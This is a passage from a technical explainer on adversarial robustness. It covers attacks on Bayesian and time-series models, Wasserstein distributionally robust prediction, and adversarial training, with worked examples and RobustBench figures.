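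Real networks have finite width, images probably do not lie on a flat subspace, and nobody can compute the true posterior of a large network. The theorem covers only the average slope at points on the surface, so a search that starts slightly off the surface may find a slope to follow. The theorem also does not rule out changes in the forecast's spread. In the example with b, if b has a posterior variance of 1, moving to x₂ = 2 adds 4 to the forecast's variance while leaving its mean unchanged.

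The experiments on handwritten digits disagree sharply. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without an attack and under PGD:

| Study and pixel budget | Network | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bortolussi and colleagues, 0.1 | Ordinary | 98.4 | 33.4 |
| | Variational inference | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 91.4 | 86.4 |
| Feng and colleagues, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.3 | 1.1 |
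| | Variational inference | 99.2 | 0.6 |
| | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3 | 0.6 |

The larger budget explains some of the gap, but Feng and colleagues also tried smaller budgets and found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks. They then examined the code behind earlier claims of robustness. For networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, correcting the attack reduced accuracy under PGD from the reported 97% to 2.2%.

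They found three faults. Some of the networks' scores were so large that the gradients became numerically zero. The code also converted scores into probabilities twice, which turns complete certainty about one of ten classes into a probability of 0.23 and weakens the gradient. And the attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, when it should have used the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction.

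This last fault matters because the average loss can be high while the averaged prediction is still right. Suppose there are two classes, and two networks give the correct answer probabilities of 0.99 and 0.03 at one input and 0.3 each at another. The average loss is 1.76 at the first input and 1.20 at the second, so the flawed attack selects the first. But the averaged prediction is right at the first input, where the correct answer gets a probability of 0.51, and wrong at the second, where it gets 0.3.

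Bortolussi and colleagues also tested an attack that does not compute gradients, and it too was much less successful on Bayesian networks. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) had proposed such tests because vanishing gradients made gradient attacks hard to trust. However, the attack Bortolussi and colleagues chose estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at nearby inputs. If the averaged loss is almost flat around an image, this attack will also have trouble, even when a bad input exists further away.

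Feng and colleagues dispute the claim that the theorem explains the behaviour of networks people can train, but not the theorem itself. Bortolussi and colleagues' paper does not answer this criticism, because the journal accepted the final version in March 2024, shortly before *Attacking Bayes* appeared. That version still describes an attack that averages the gradients of individual losses. On present evidence, Feng and colleagues have the better case, and being Bayesian is not enough reason to expect a network to resist attacks. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) take the same view in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*.

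### Forecasts of time series

A probabilistic time-series model usually forecasts one step at a time. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next value, draws a value from that distribution, and feeds it back in to forecast the following step. Repeating the whole forecast many times gives a sample of possible futures. The distribution of a value twenty steps ahead has no formula, because it depends on all the random draws before it.

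Dang-Nhu and colleagues attack such models by changing the recorded past. The attacker picks any statistic of the future path, such as the price of an option on a share, and moves its expected value towards a target. This is the point attack with the past values as covariates. Reparametrisation works here because each value is its mean plus its standard deviation times independent noise, so the attacker can trace a change in the past through the whole simulated future. Dang-Nhu and colleagues also cover forecasts that depend on a later event, such as the price staying above some level, by weighting each simulated path by the probability of that event. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) states the same objective for several statistics at once. An attacker could set targets for the averages of y and y² to raise a forecast's variance without moving its mean.

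Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six large models that forecast new series without further training. They built each target forecast from the model's original one by scaling it, flipping it, adding a steady drift or shifting a few selected time steps. Such a target stays close to the original forecast, so the result is harder to spot than if the target were arbitrary. Small changes to the inputs steered the forecasts towards these targets.

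The feasible set limits how many past values the attacker can change and how far each can move. By default, the attacker changes the most recent values, which have the most influence. As written, the limit on each change is proportional to the variance of the series, so its size relative to the data depends on the units. Switching from kilowatts to watts would multiply the data by 1,000 but the limit by a million. A limit proportional to the standard deviation would scale with the data.

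An attacker can change the forecast for one time series without altering that series. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, studied models that forecast many related series together. They damaged the forecast for one series by making a few small changes to the past values of a handful of others. A company that protects only its own sales figures could therefore still get a bad sales forecast if its model also uses data that outsiders supply.

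## How do worst-case inputs relate to distributionally robust prediction?

An evasion attack changes one input at a time. A developer may also worry that future cases as a group will differ from the recorded ones, because of attackers or for innocent reasons such as a new sensor or a change in who applies for loans. Distributionally robust prediction means choosing the predictor whose expected loss is lowest under the worst data distribution in a stated set. Write P̂ for the distribution of the recorded cases, B for a set of distributions around it, and θ for the predictor's parameters. The problem is to

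choose θ to minimise the largest value of E[L(f_θ(x), y)] over all distributions Q in B, where (x, y) follows Q.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so the set of distributions he considered contains many that ample data would rule out. Later researchers used sets of distributions close to the data. Under one common measure of closeness, the worst distribution in the set is exactly the one an attacker produces by attacking every input separately.

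### The Wasserstein distance

Picture the recorded data as n piles of probability, each of size 1/n, with one pile at each case. To turn P̂ into another distribution Q, someone has to move probability from place to place. If d is the distance that each bit of probability travels, the p-Wasserstein distance is

W_p(P̂, Q) = (average of dᵖ)^(1/p),

under the plan that makes this number smallest. For p = ∞, the average gives way to the longest distance that any probability travels. A Wasserstein ball of radius δ contains every Q with W_p(P̂, Q) ≤ δ.

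Suppose one of four widely separated cases moves by 2 and the others don't move. The distance between the old and new datasets is then 0.5 under W₁, 1 under W₂ and 2 under W_∞. A ball of radius 1 around the old dataset therefore contains the new one if p is 1 or 2, but not if p is ∞.

The rule for measuring d determines what can change. For evasion attacks, researchers usually set

d = ‖x′ − x‖ if y′ = y, and d = ∞ otherwise.

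No budget is then large enough to change an outcome, so only the covariates move. This is the kept-outcome objective in new notation.

### Separate budgets and shared budgets

With p = ∞, no probability can travel further than δ. Each pile can go anywhere within δ of its starting point, and what happens to one pile does not restrict the others. The attacker does best by moving each whole pile to the worst input within reach, so

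worst expected loss = average over the data of max L(f(x′), yᵢ), where ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ δ.

Kuhn and colleagues prove this for upper semicontinuous losses (those without downward jumps at their peaks) on a closed and bounded set of possible cases. Peyré's *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) proves a version for recorded data that requires only the balls around the recorded cases to be compact. The right-hand side is the inner part of the formula that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training, so their method is distributionally robust prediction with an ∞-Wasserstein ball.

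With a finite p, the limit applies to the average of dᵖ over the whole dataset, so the attacker can leave some inputs alone and move others further than δ. Suppose a classifier correctly labels four images whose distances to the decision boundary are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3. The radius is 1, and an image on the boundary counts as an error.

- With p = ∞, the attacker can reach the boundary with two images, for an error rate of 50%.
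- With p = 2, the squared distances can add up to 4. Moving the three nearest images uses 3.5, and the remaining 0.5 moves a small part of the fourth pile, for an error rate of 76%.
- With p = 1, the distances can add up to 4. The three nearest images use 3, and the remaining 1 moves a third of the fourth pile, for an error rate of 83%.

The error rate rises as p falls because the balls are nested. For any pair of distributions, W_p never decreases as p increases, so at a fixed radius the p = ∞ ball lies inside the p = 2 ball, which lies inside the p = 1 ball.

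An attacker cannot move a third of one image, but in this kind of problem at most one data point's probability mass ever needs to be split, which hardly matters in a large dataset. Who controls the budget matters more. A fraudster who submits a thousand loan applications can put most of the effort into the promising ones, so a shared budget makes sense. A thousand unconnected borrowers cannot share unused budget, so a finite p, which allows sharing, overstates the danger in their case.

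### Putting a price on movement

Searching over all distributions in a ball looks hopeless, but duality splits the problem into a separate search for each case. Suppose the attacker pays a price λ for each unit of dᵖ. Any plan within the budget has an average dᵖ of at most δᵖ, so its average loss is at most

λδᵖ + average of (loss − λdᵖ).

This can only rise if each case moves to the input where the loss minus the payment is largest. For every λ ≥ 0, therefore,

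worst expected loss ≤ λδᵖ + (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ of [L(f(x′), yᵢ) − λ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ᵖ].

Under mild conditions, the best choice of λ turns the inequality into an equality. Stefansson and colleagues start their analysis of linear regression from this result. The attacker's search no longer needs a projection, because the penalty discourages large changes.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2018) subtracts a penalty λ‖x′ − x‖₂² from the loss, with λ fixed in advance. This can make the search easy. Let M again be the limit on how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the input moves. The loss then curves upwards by at most M in any direction, while the penalty curves upwards by 2λ. If λ exceeds M/2, the loss minus the penalty is concave with a single peak, and gradient ascent with small enough steps finds it.

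In the running example, the loss at (0.5, 0) is 0.25 and M is 10, so λ must exceed 5. With λ = 10, loss minus penalty is largest at (0.6, −0.2), where the prediction is −1, the loss is 1 and the penalty is 0.5, for a difference of 0.5. If λ is 5 or less, the difference has no maximum because it can grow without limit as the input moves farther away.

Because the peak is the true maximum, the inequality above proves an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas ordinary gradient search gives a lower bound. In the example, the loss is at most 10δ² + 0.5 for any L2 budget δ. The bound is 0.6 at a budget of 0.1, where the true worst case is 0.524, and it is exact at a budget of 0.224.

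The guarantee is much weaker for neural networks, where M is often unknown or infinite. Even a finite M can be so large that the penalty allows only tiny changes, and the proof then covers only shifts too small to matter.

Peyré points out that fixing the penalty is also not the same as fixing the budget. With λ = 10, the input in the example moves by 0.224. If the predictor's error there were 2 instead of 0.5, the input would move by 0.894. The size of the attack therefore changes during training as the predictor changes.

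### The worst distribution for linear regression

For a linear predictor with squared loss, Stefansson and colleagues found an exact formula for every p from 2 to ∞. Let rᵢ be the error on case i, ‖β‖\* the dual norm of the coefficients, and tᵢ the distance that the attacker moves case i. The worst expected loss is the largest value of

(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖\*)², where the average of tᵢᵖ is at most δᵖ.

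Each term is the single-input formula from the account of gradient search, with a budget that can now differ between cases. Take two cases with errors of 0 and 1, a dual norm of 1 and a radius of 1:

| p | Movement of the case with error 0 | Movement of the case with error 1 | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.12 | 2.57 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.91 |

With p = 2, the attacker spends everything on the case that the predictor already gets wrong. Expanding the squares shows why. The average loss is

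½(t₁² + t₂² + 1 + 2t₂),

and the budget fixes t₁² + t₂² at 2, so the attacker can gain only by raising t₂. In a larger dataset with p = 2, the best attack moves each case in proportion to its error.

Which images the attacker perturbs depends on the loss. Under classification error, the attacker gains nothing by perturbing an image that the model already misclassifies, so it uses its budget on the correctly classified images closest to the decision boundary.

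The formula fails for p below 2 if the covariates can take any value. With p = 1 and a radius of 0.1, the attacker can move a thousandth of the probability by 100, which adds about 10 to the expected squared loss when the dual norm is 1. Moving a millionth of it by 100,000 adds about 10,000. The radius limits the average of distance raised to the power p, and squared loss grows faster than that, so the worst expected loss is infinite for every predictor with a nonzero coefficient. Absolute error grows only in proportion to distance, so its worst expected loss stays finite with p = 1. Kuhn and colleagues show that for a convex loss with bounded slope, the worst expected loss with p = 1 is the ordinary expected loss plus δ times the steepest slope.

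### Robustness as a penalty on coefficients

For p = 2, the formula simplifies to

(√(average of rᵢ²) + δ‖β‖\*)².

If the attacker's distance is L∞, minimising the worst expected loss means minimising the root-mean-square error plus δ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Statisticians already knew this method as the square-root Lasso, and use it to find the few covariates that matter among many. It shrinks the coefficients and sets many of them to zero.

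A good penalty δ for the square-root Lasso does not depend on the noise level of the outcomes, which is usually unknown. Researchers had shown the same for adversarially trained linear regression, which is the case p = ∞. Stefansson and colleagues proved it for every p between these two cases. With n observations and d covariates, δ should be proportional to √(log d / n).

Error here is the average squared gap between the fitted and the true predictions at the training inputs. If the noise is normally distributed and the covariates are bounded, this choice of δ makes the error shrink at least as fast as 1/√n with high probability. The error shrinks as fast as 1/n if the true predictor also uses few covariates and the covariates are not too strongly correlated. Simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞ matched both rates. These rates are upper bounds, so a particular p may still give lower error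 on some datasets.

The guarantees concern accuracy on data that no attacker has altered, and they require a radius that shrinks as data accumulate, to about a tenth of its size with a hundred times as many observations. A spammer does not become weaker when the filter's owner collects more email. So a δ chosen to estimate the coefficients well does not describe an attacker's budget, even though the formula is the same.

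If the radius is too large, the best coefficients are all zero and the predictor ignores its covariates. Stefansson and colleagues give the exact radius above which this happens. Suppose there are two cases with x = 1, one with outcome 0 and one with outcome 1, and the predictor is βx. The threshold is 1 for p = ∞ and 0.71 for p = 2. It is lower for p = 2 because the attacker can share the budget between the cases.

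### Distributional attacks on neural networks

No exact formula exists for neural networks, so Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, extended projected gradient search to whole datasets. For a small radius, they approximate the worst expected loss by

ordinary expected loss + δ × (average of ‖gᵢ‖\*^q)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at input i. With p = ∞, q is 1 and the second factor is the average size of the gradient. With p = 2, it is the root-mean-square size.

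The same calculation gives the steps, in which each input moves in its own steepest direction by a distance proportional to ‖gᵢ‖\*^(q−1). With p = ∞, the exponent is zero, so all inputs move equally far, and if distance is measured in L∞, these are the usual sign steps. With p = 2, an input whose loss is twice as sensitive moves twice as far. After each step, a projection returns the whole dataset to the Wasserstein ball.

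The attacks targeted published CIFAR-10 networks that had been among the most robust to ordinary attacks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The "scale-free loss" is the AutoAttack loss that ignores the scale of the class scores.

| Attack | L∞, radius 8/255 | L2, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets (p = ∞), AutoAttack | 57.66 | 75.78 |
| Shared budget (p = 2), cross-entropy | 61.32 | 74.62 |
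| Shared budget (p = 2), scale-free loss | 79.00 | 78.69 |
| Shared budget (p = 2), loss set to 0 after an error | 45.46 | 61.69 |

An attacker with a shared budget can do everything that one with separate budgets can, so the true accuracy cannot be higher in the lower rows, and the figures of 61.32% and 79.00% must come from failed searches. Cross-entropy and the scale-free loss both keep rising after an image is misclassified, so the search keeps using budget on images that are already wrong. The last version of the attack stops using budget on an image once it is misclassified, which leaves more for the other images.

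Bai and colleagues also used their approximation to estimate accuracy under attack without running an attack. This took about half a second for 100 images and a common type of network, compared with 401 seconds for AutoAttack. One of the estimates, which they call a lower bound, is reliable only for small radii. At 8/255, it exceeded the accuracy measured under attack for some networks.

### Choosing how to spend the budget

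In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) search for bad inputs and allocate the budget in separate steps. Their attack first collects several candidate inputs for each image. A linear program then calculates how much of each image's probability to send to each candidate, so as to cause the most errors within the budget.

They also reduce how far the images are moved. If an attack finds a misclassified input, they use binary search along the line between it and the original image to get close to the point where the label changes. An error closer to the original uses less of the budget, which leaves more for other images.

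The table shows the percentage accuracy of one small network for each of three image collections. The L∞ radius was 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. "Direct" is Bai and colleagues' attack, and "reallocated" is the same search with extra candidates and the linear program. The next column uses Le and colleagues' own search for nearby errors.

| Dataset | No attack | p = ∞, AutoAttack | p = 2, direct | p = 2, reallocated | p = 2, own search | p = 1, best attack |
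|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59 | 55.54 | 46.71 | 31.42 | 25.19 | 12.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45 | 27.68 | 14.52 | 8.14 | 4.09 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | 52.92 | 25.26 | 15.26 | 8.29 | 2.65 | 0.00 |

Reallocation lowered accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points, but not all of that drop can be attributed to the linear program, because the reallocated attack also used shortened journeys and candidates from a search with four times the radius. Across all the networks tested, the shortening alone lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points for p = 1 and p = 2, depending on the dataset and the attack. The paper's own search gave the lowest accuracy at p = 2 on all 18 networks, apart from a tie at zero on one undefended network.

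With the radius fixed at 8/255, the same CIFAR-10 network classifies 56%, 25% or 13% of the images correctly, depending on p. A "distributionally robust accuracy" is therefore ambiguous unless it is reported with both p and the radius. With p = ∞, reallocation made almost no difference, as expected, because each input has its own budget, which can't be transferred to another input.

### Cross-entropy can rank models backwards

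Developers often compare models by their worst expected cross-entropy because cross-entropy is easier to optimise than the error rate. Le and colleagues prove that this can rank the models in the wrong order, even if the search finds the exact worst case.

Take a problem with two classes and separate budgets. Model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 at every input. It never makes a mistake, and its cross-entropy is always 0.60. Model B gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 almost everywhere, but an attacker can move 80% of the inputs to places where it gives only 0.49. Its worst expected cross-entropy is

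0.8 × 0.713 + 0.2 × 0.010 = 0.57.

Model B has a lower worst-case loss than model A, but its robust accuracy is only 20%, compared with 100% for model A. If the probabilities were closer to 0.5, the accuracy gap could be almost 100 points.

The problem that Robey and colleagues found in attacks on a single model disappears when there are only two classes, but the ranking problem remains. Le and colleagues show that the ranking problem can arise at every positive radius and for every p, and that it also affects the margin loss. A loss always ranks models in the same order as robust accuracy only if it takes one value for correct predictions and a higher one for errors, with the same gap for every class, and no such loss has a useful gradient.

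The theorem shows only that reversals are possible. On the CIFAR-10 test set, Le and colleagues compared one trained network with eight others. One of the eight had a higher robust accuracy and a higher worst-case cross-entropy than the first network, for p = 1, 2 and ∞. They also produced total reversals, with 0% accuracy for the model with the lower cross-entropy and 100% for the other, but only by picking a single suitable image for each pair. In practice, the problem can be avoided with little extra work by using a smooth loss to find candidate inputs and then counting the errors on them.

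### Reweighting cases instead of moving them

Some shifts change how common each kind of case is without changing the cases themselves. Suppose 90% of a lender's past borrowers had salaries and 10% were self-employed, and the predictor's average loss is 0.1 on the first group and 0.5 on the second. The overall loss is 0.14. If the self-employed share rises to 25%, the overall loss rises to 0.20.

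Sets based on f-divergences describe this kind of shift. If case i has probability pᵢ in the data and qᵢ in the new distribution, the divergence is

Σᵢ pᵢ f(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier account of log loss. For the change from 10% to 25% self-employed, it is 0.092. Within a Kullback–Leibler ball, the worst distribution multiplies each case's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

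This divergence is infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to an unrecorded case. The worst distribution in the ball therefore only reweights recorded inputs, and finding it requires no input gradient. A classifier with zero loss on every recorded image has zero loss under any such reweighting, yet an attacker may be able to fool it by changing each pixel slightly. A small ∞-Wasserstein ball covers these pixel changes but not a change in the share of self-employed borrowers, unless self-employed and other borrowers have nearly identical covariates.

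Total variation is an f-divergence that does allow new cases. A total-variation ball of radius r contains every distribution made by replacing up to a fraction r of the probability with anything. The worst of these distributions takes probability from the cases with the lowest losses and gives it to the case with the highest possible loss. The distance between cases doesn't matter, so slightly brightening one pixel of a photograph counts as much as swapping it for another photograph. This suits a dataset in which a few records may be complete nonsense. Kuhn and colleagues also describe the Lévy–Prokhorov ball, in which every case can move by up to r and a fraction r of the cases can become anything.

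### Letting the outcomes change

The label-preserving distance rules out any change in outcomes, so it cannot describe a recession in which borrowers with the same income default more often. One alternative is to give outcomes a finite price κ:

d = ‖x′ − x‖ + κ|y′ − y|.

For a linear predictor, one unit of budget changes the error by up to ‖β‖\* when used on the covariates and by 1/κ when used on the outcome. The attacker chooses the larger effect, so the formulas for linear regression still hold with ‖β‖\* replaced by the larger of ‖β‖\* and 1/κ. In the running example with an L2 distance, the dual norm ‖β‖\* is 2.24, so the attacker still changes only the covariates if κ is 1 (1/κ = 1) but changes the outcome if κ is 0.25 (1/κ = 4).

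Once ‖β‖\* is below 1/κ, the developer gains no extra protection by shrinking the coefficients further, because the attacker is no longer using them. Bai and colleagues, who work with classifiers, likewise note that regression with changeable outcomes would need a different distance.

A reweighting set can also include changes in the relation between covariates and outcomes if the weights apply to pairs (x, y). For example, among recorded borrowers with an income of $40,000, those who defaulted can receive more weight. Reweighting cannot add defaults to a group that had none. If the developer reweights only by x, the default rate at each income stays fixed, so the set includes a change in who applies but not a recession that raises those rates.

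### Why natural shift is seldom the worst case

A Wasserstein ball lets each case move in the direction that hurts most, given its own error. Nature has no reason to do this. Suppose a linear predictor has the coefficients of the running example, and its errors are 0.5 on half the cases and −0.5 on the other half. Its average squared loss is 0.25. Each input now moves by an L2 distance of 0.2, in one of three ways:

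| Kind of shift | Average squared loss |
|---|---|
| Each input moves in a random direction | 0.35 |
| All inputs move together, in the worst common direction | 0.45 |
| Each input moves in its own worst direction | 0.90 |

A recalibrated sensor shifts every reading the same way. This makes the positive errors larger and the negative ones smaller, or the reverse, so the effects on the loss partly cancel. An attacker raises the inputs with positive errors and lowers the others, so nothing cancels. With two covariates, a random shift adds 0.10 to the loss and an attack adds 0.65. The difference grows with the number of covariates.

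Defenders of worst-case guarantees can answer that nobody knows in advance how the world will change, and that a guarantee for the whole ball covers every possibility in it. This is a good argument when the ball is small and an error would be very harmful. It is weaker when the guarantee makes errors larger under ordinary conditions, or when the true shift lies outside the ball.

Choosing the radius from the data so that a small ball contains the true distribution with high probability can require an impractical amount of data. The general bound that Bai and colleagues use for the distance between a sample of N cases and its source shrinks only as N^(−1/n), where n is the number of covariates, so halving the bound takes 2ⁿ times as much data. For small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values, that factor has 925 digits. The linear-regression results avoid this problem because they bound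 the error of one kind of predictor directly, without requiring the ball to contain the true distribution.

A developer who knows something about the likely shift can usually do better by considering a smaller set of possible shifts. If the mix of customers may change, a lender can reweight the groups it knows about. If a sensor may drift, its owner can test shifts that move all the readings by the same amount. Separate worst-case changes to each input are the right model when someone can see or guess the predictor's errors and gains by making them worse.

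## Does training on worst-case inputs protect a predictor?

Adversarial training makes image classifiers much harder to fool with the kind of change used in training. It protects them far less reliably against other changes, and it usually costs some accuracy on unaltered inputs. The version that Mądry and colleagues made standard repeats three steps on small batches of training data:

1. Hold the parameters fixed and run projected gradient search from a random point near each input.
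2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the altered inputs, keeping the original outcomes.
3. Move the parameters a short way against that gradient.

For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, each search took seven steps of 2/255 within an L∞ budget of 8/255. It needed no restarts because each image got a new random start on every pass through the training data.

### Danskin's theorem

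The second step seems to leave something out. The worst-case input depends on the parameters, so it moves when they change, yet the gradient treats it as fixed. Danskin's theorem shows when this is harmless. Write

φ(θ) = max L(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ in X(x).

If the loss is smooth enough in θ and a single input x\* attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss φ is the gradient of L(f_θ(x\*), y) with x\* held fixed. Moving x\* slightly within the feasible set does not increase the loss to first order, so only the direct effect of the parameters contributes to the gradient.

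In the running example, with an L∞ budget of 0.1, the worst-case input is (0.6, −0.1) and the prediction there is −0.8. The gradient of the loss with respect to the coefficients is 2 × (−0.8) × (0.6, −0.1) = (−0.96, 0.16). Differentiating the exact worst-case loss, (|r| + 0.1‖β‖₁)², gives the same gradient. A training step on the worst-case input shrinks both coefficients, consistent with the penalty on coefficients in robust linear regression, whereas an ordinary step would change only the first.

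The theorem is less helpful when two inputs tie for the worst. Take the predictor f(x) = x + b with b = 0, an input of 0, an outcome of 0 and a budget of 1. The inputs 1 and −1 are equally bad. The gradient at 1 is positive, so training on 1 lowers b, which raises the loss at −1, although b = 0 was already the best value. Mądry and colleagues overlook this case in their proof. They show that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and conclude that it must fall in the opposite direction. Exact ties are probably rare in practice.

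An approximate search is a bigger problem. If it stops at a local maximum, the update lowers the loss there but may raise it at a worse input that the search missed. Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still holds for an attacker confined to the region where that local maximum is the highest point, but real attackers aren't confined to that region.

### Training on a weak attack

Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on the one-step attack, FGSM. These are the accuracies of their larger CIFAR-10 network, in per cent:

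| Training | No attack | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| On one-step attacks | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| On PGD, 7 steps | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The second network is more accurate on attacked images than on untouched ones. The one-step attack uses the correct label to produce a narrow range of changes, and the network learns to recognise them. Its training loss is very low, but PGD attacks against it succeed every time.

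One-step training is still attractive because it is cheap, and researchers have found ways to make it fail less often. You and Lee timed several methods on CIFAR-10 with a small network and one graphics card:

| Training | Hours | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 94.6 | 0.0 |
| One step, with strong random noise | 0.58 | 81.2 | 45.2 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 2.34 | 81.5 | 48.3 |
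| TRADES, 10 steps | 3.50 | 82.1 | 50.2 |

TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any difference between the predictions at x and x′. A method by You and Lee replaces the loss at the altered input with an upper bound on it. Using this bound in PGD training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.3% to 49.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point. The bound covers only the altered input that the search found, so the method still depends on a good search. Combining You and Lee's method with a one-step method prone to collapse lowered robust accuracy from 43.3% to 38.5%.

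Longer training can also make a network less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls as training continues. You and Lee therefore kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on separate validation images.

### Robust accuracy in 2017 and now

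In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained networks on worst-case inputs. Their network for handwritten digits was 89.3% accurate under their strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their CIFAR-10 network was 45.8% accurate under the strongest attack they tried on it.

The digit network had learned to use only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each of these compared single pixels with a threshold, which erases any small change to a dark pixel. Thresholding suits digits because their images are nearly black and white, but photographs have no such gap between dark and light pixels. When the researchers built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

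Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, keep a public ranking of defended models, tested mainly with AutoAttack. The most robust model in each category has these accuracies, in per cent:

| Images and budget | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.54 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.62 | 59.68 |

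Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks has risen from 46% to 74%, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than the PGD attack used in 2017. The top entry is the 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues.

Progress on this ranking seems to have slowed since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 CIFAR-10 models from the L∞ ranking, the newest from 2024. It places a different model, MeanSparse, first with 75.28%, whereas RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 73.10%. The lower figure is safer because an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

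*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) tries to improve existing models by replacing a network's final layer with one that compares the distances from an image's features to a typical point for each class. Wang reports higher robustness for several leading models after brief extra training. The new layer makes discrete choices that block gradients, so Wang sensibly attacked stand-in models as well. RobustBench doesn't accept defences that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation inside the model, because these often make the search harder without removing the bad inputs.

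### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but not what an undefended model would have scored. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 models. The robust models' average shortfall against the best undefended model of any kind ranges from 7.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under L2 to 29.5 on CIFAR-100. Much of this shortfall is unrelated to robustness, because the best undefended models use different architectures and sometimes far more data.

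Comparisons within one architecture are fairer. Where Bunzel found a figure for an undefended model with exactly the same architecture, the robust model's average shortfall was 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 under L2, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 under L∞, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many old models, and they may understate the loss due to robust training where the robust model had extra training data and the undefended one did not.

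Combining two classifiers can recover some of the accuracy that robust training loses on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists MixedNUTS, a mixture of an ordinary and a robust network, with 83.08% accuracy without an attack and 41.80% under attack. Compared with the most robust model, its accuracy is about eight points higher without an attack and less than one point lower under attack.

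### Changes outside the training set

The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit network dropped sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3, the value used in training. The accuracy of Durgule's clothing classifier also dropped sharply when the budget doubled.

Mądry and colleagues found that the digit network also resisted fairly large L2 changes, but it may be less resistant than their result suggests. A threshold gives a zero gradient for every pixel below it, so their gradient search may have missed L2 changes that push a few pixels across the threshold.

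Networks trained to resist attack can handle natural changes to an image worse than ordinary networks do. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with thick artificial fog added. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, though, and adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur.

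### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

For some data, a predictor can withstand worst-case inputs only by losing accuracy on ordinary ones. Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and the first covariate equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. A hundred further covariates each equal 0.2 times the label plus independent noise with variance 1. Each predicts the label poorly alone, but the sign of their sum matches it 97.7% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.4 can reverse the average of every weak covariate, and the sum is then right only 2.3% of the time. No classifier can exceed 90% accuracy against an attacker with this budget, even with more data or a larger model, and one that reaches 90% has to give up the extra accuracy that the weak covariates offer on unaltered inputs.

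Wang argues more generally that a classifier has to respond to small differences in an image's features to tell similar classes apart, and that an attacker can exploit this sensitivity. Wang proves that the scores from ordinary final layers, which multiply features by weights, usually have larger relative changes than those from layers based on distance. But the label depends on which score is highest, not on relative changes. Expanding the squared distance ‖z − w‖² shows that choosing the nearest class point w for features z is the same as choosing the highest value of 2z·w − ‖w‖², which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The two kinds of layer can therefore have the same decision boundaries, and any difference in robustness must come from training or from the attack.

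The argument that the loss of ordinary accuracy is not inherent is that it shrinks with more resources. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, PGD training lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.7% to 79.4% for a small network but only from 95.2% to 87.3% for a wider one. They suggest that a boundary that stays away from every training image has to be more complicated, so a small network cannot represent it. Under PGD training, their smallest digit networks put every image in the same class.

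RobustBench contains several useful pairs of models:

| Images | What changed | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Extra images, same network | 85.29 → 91.10 | 57.14 → 65.87 |
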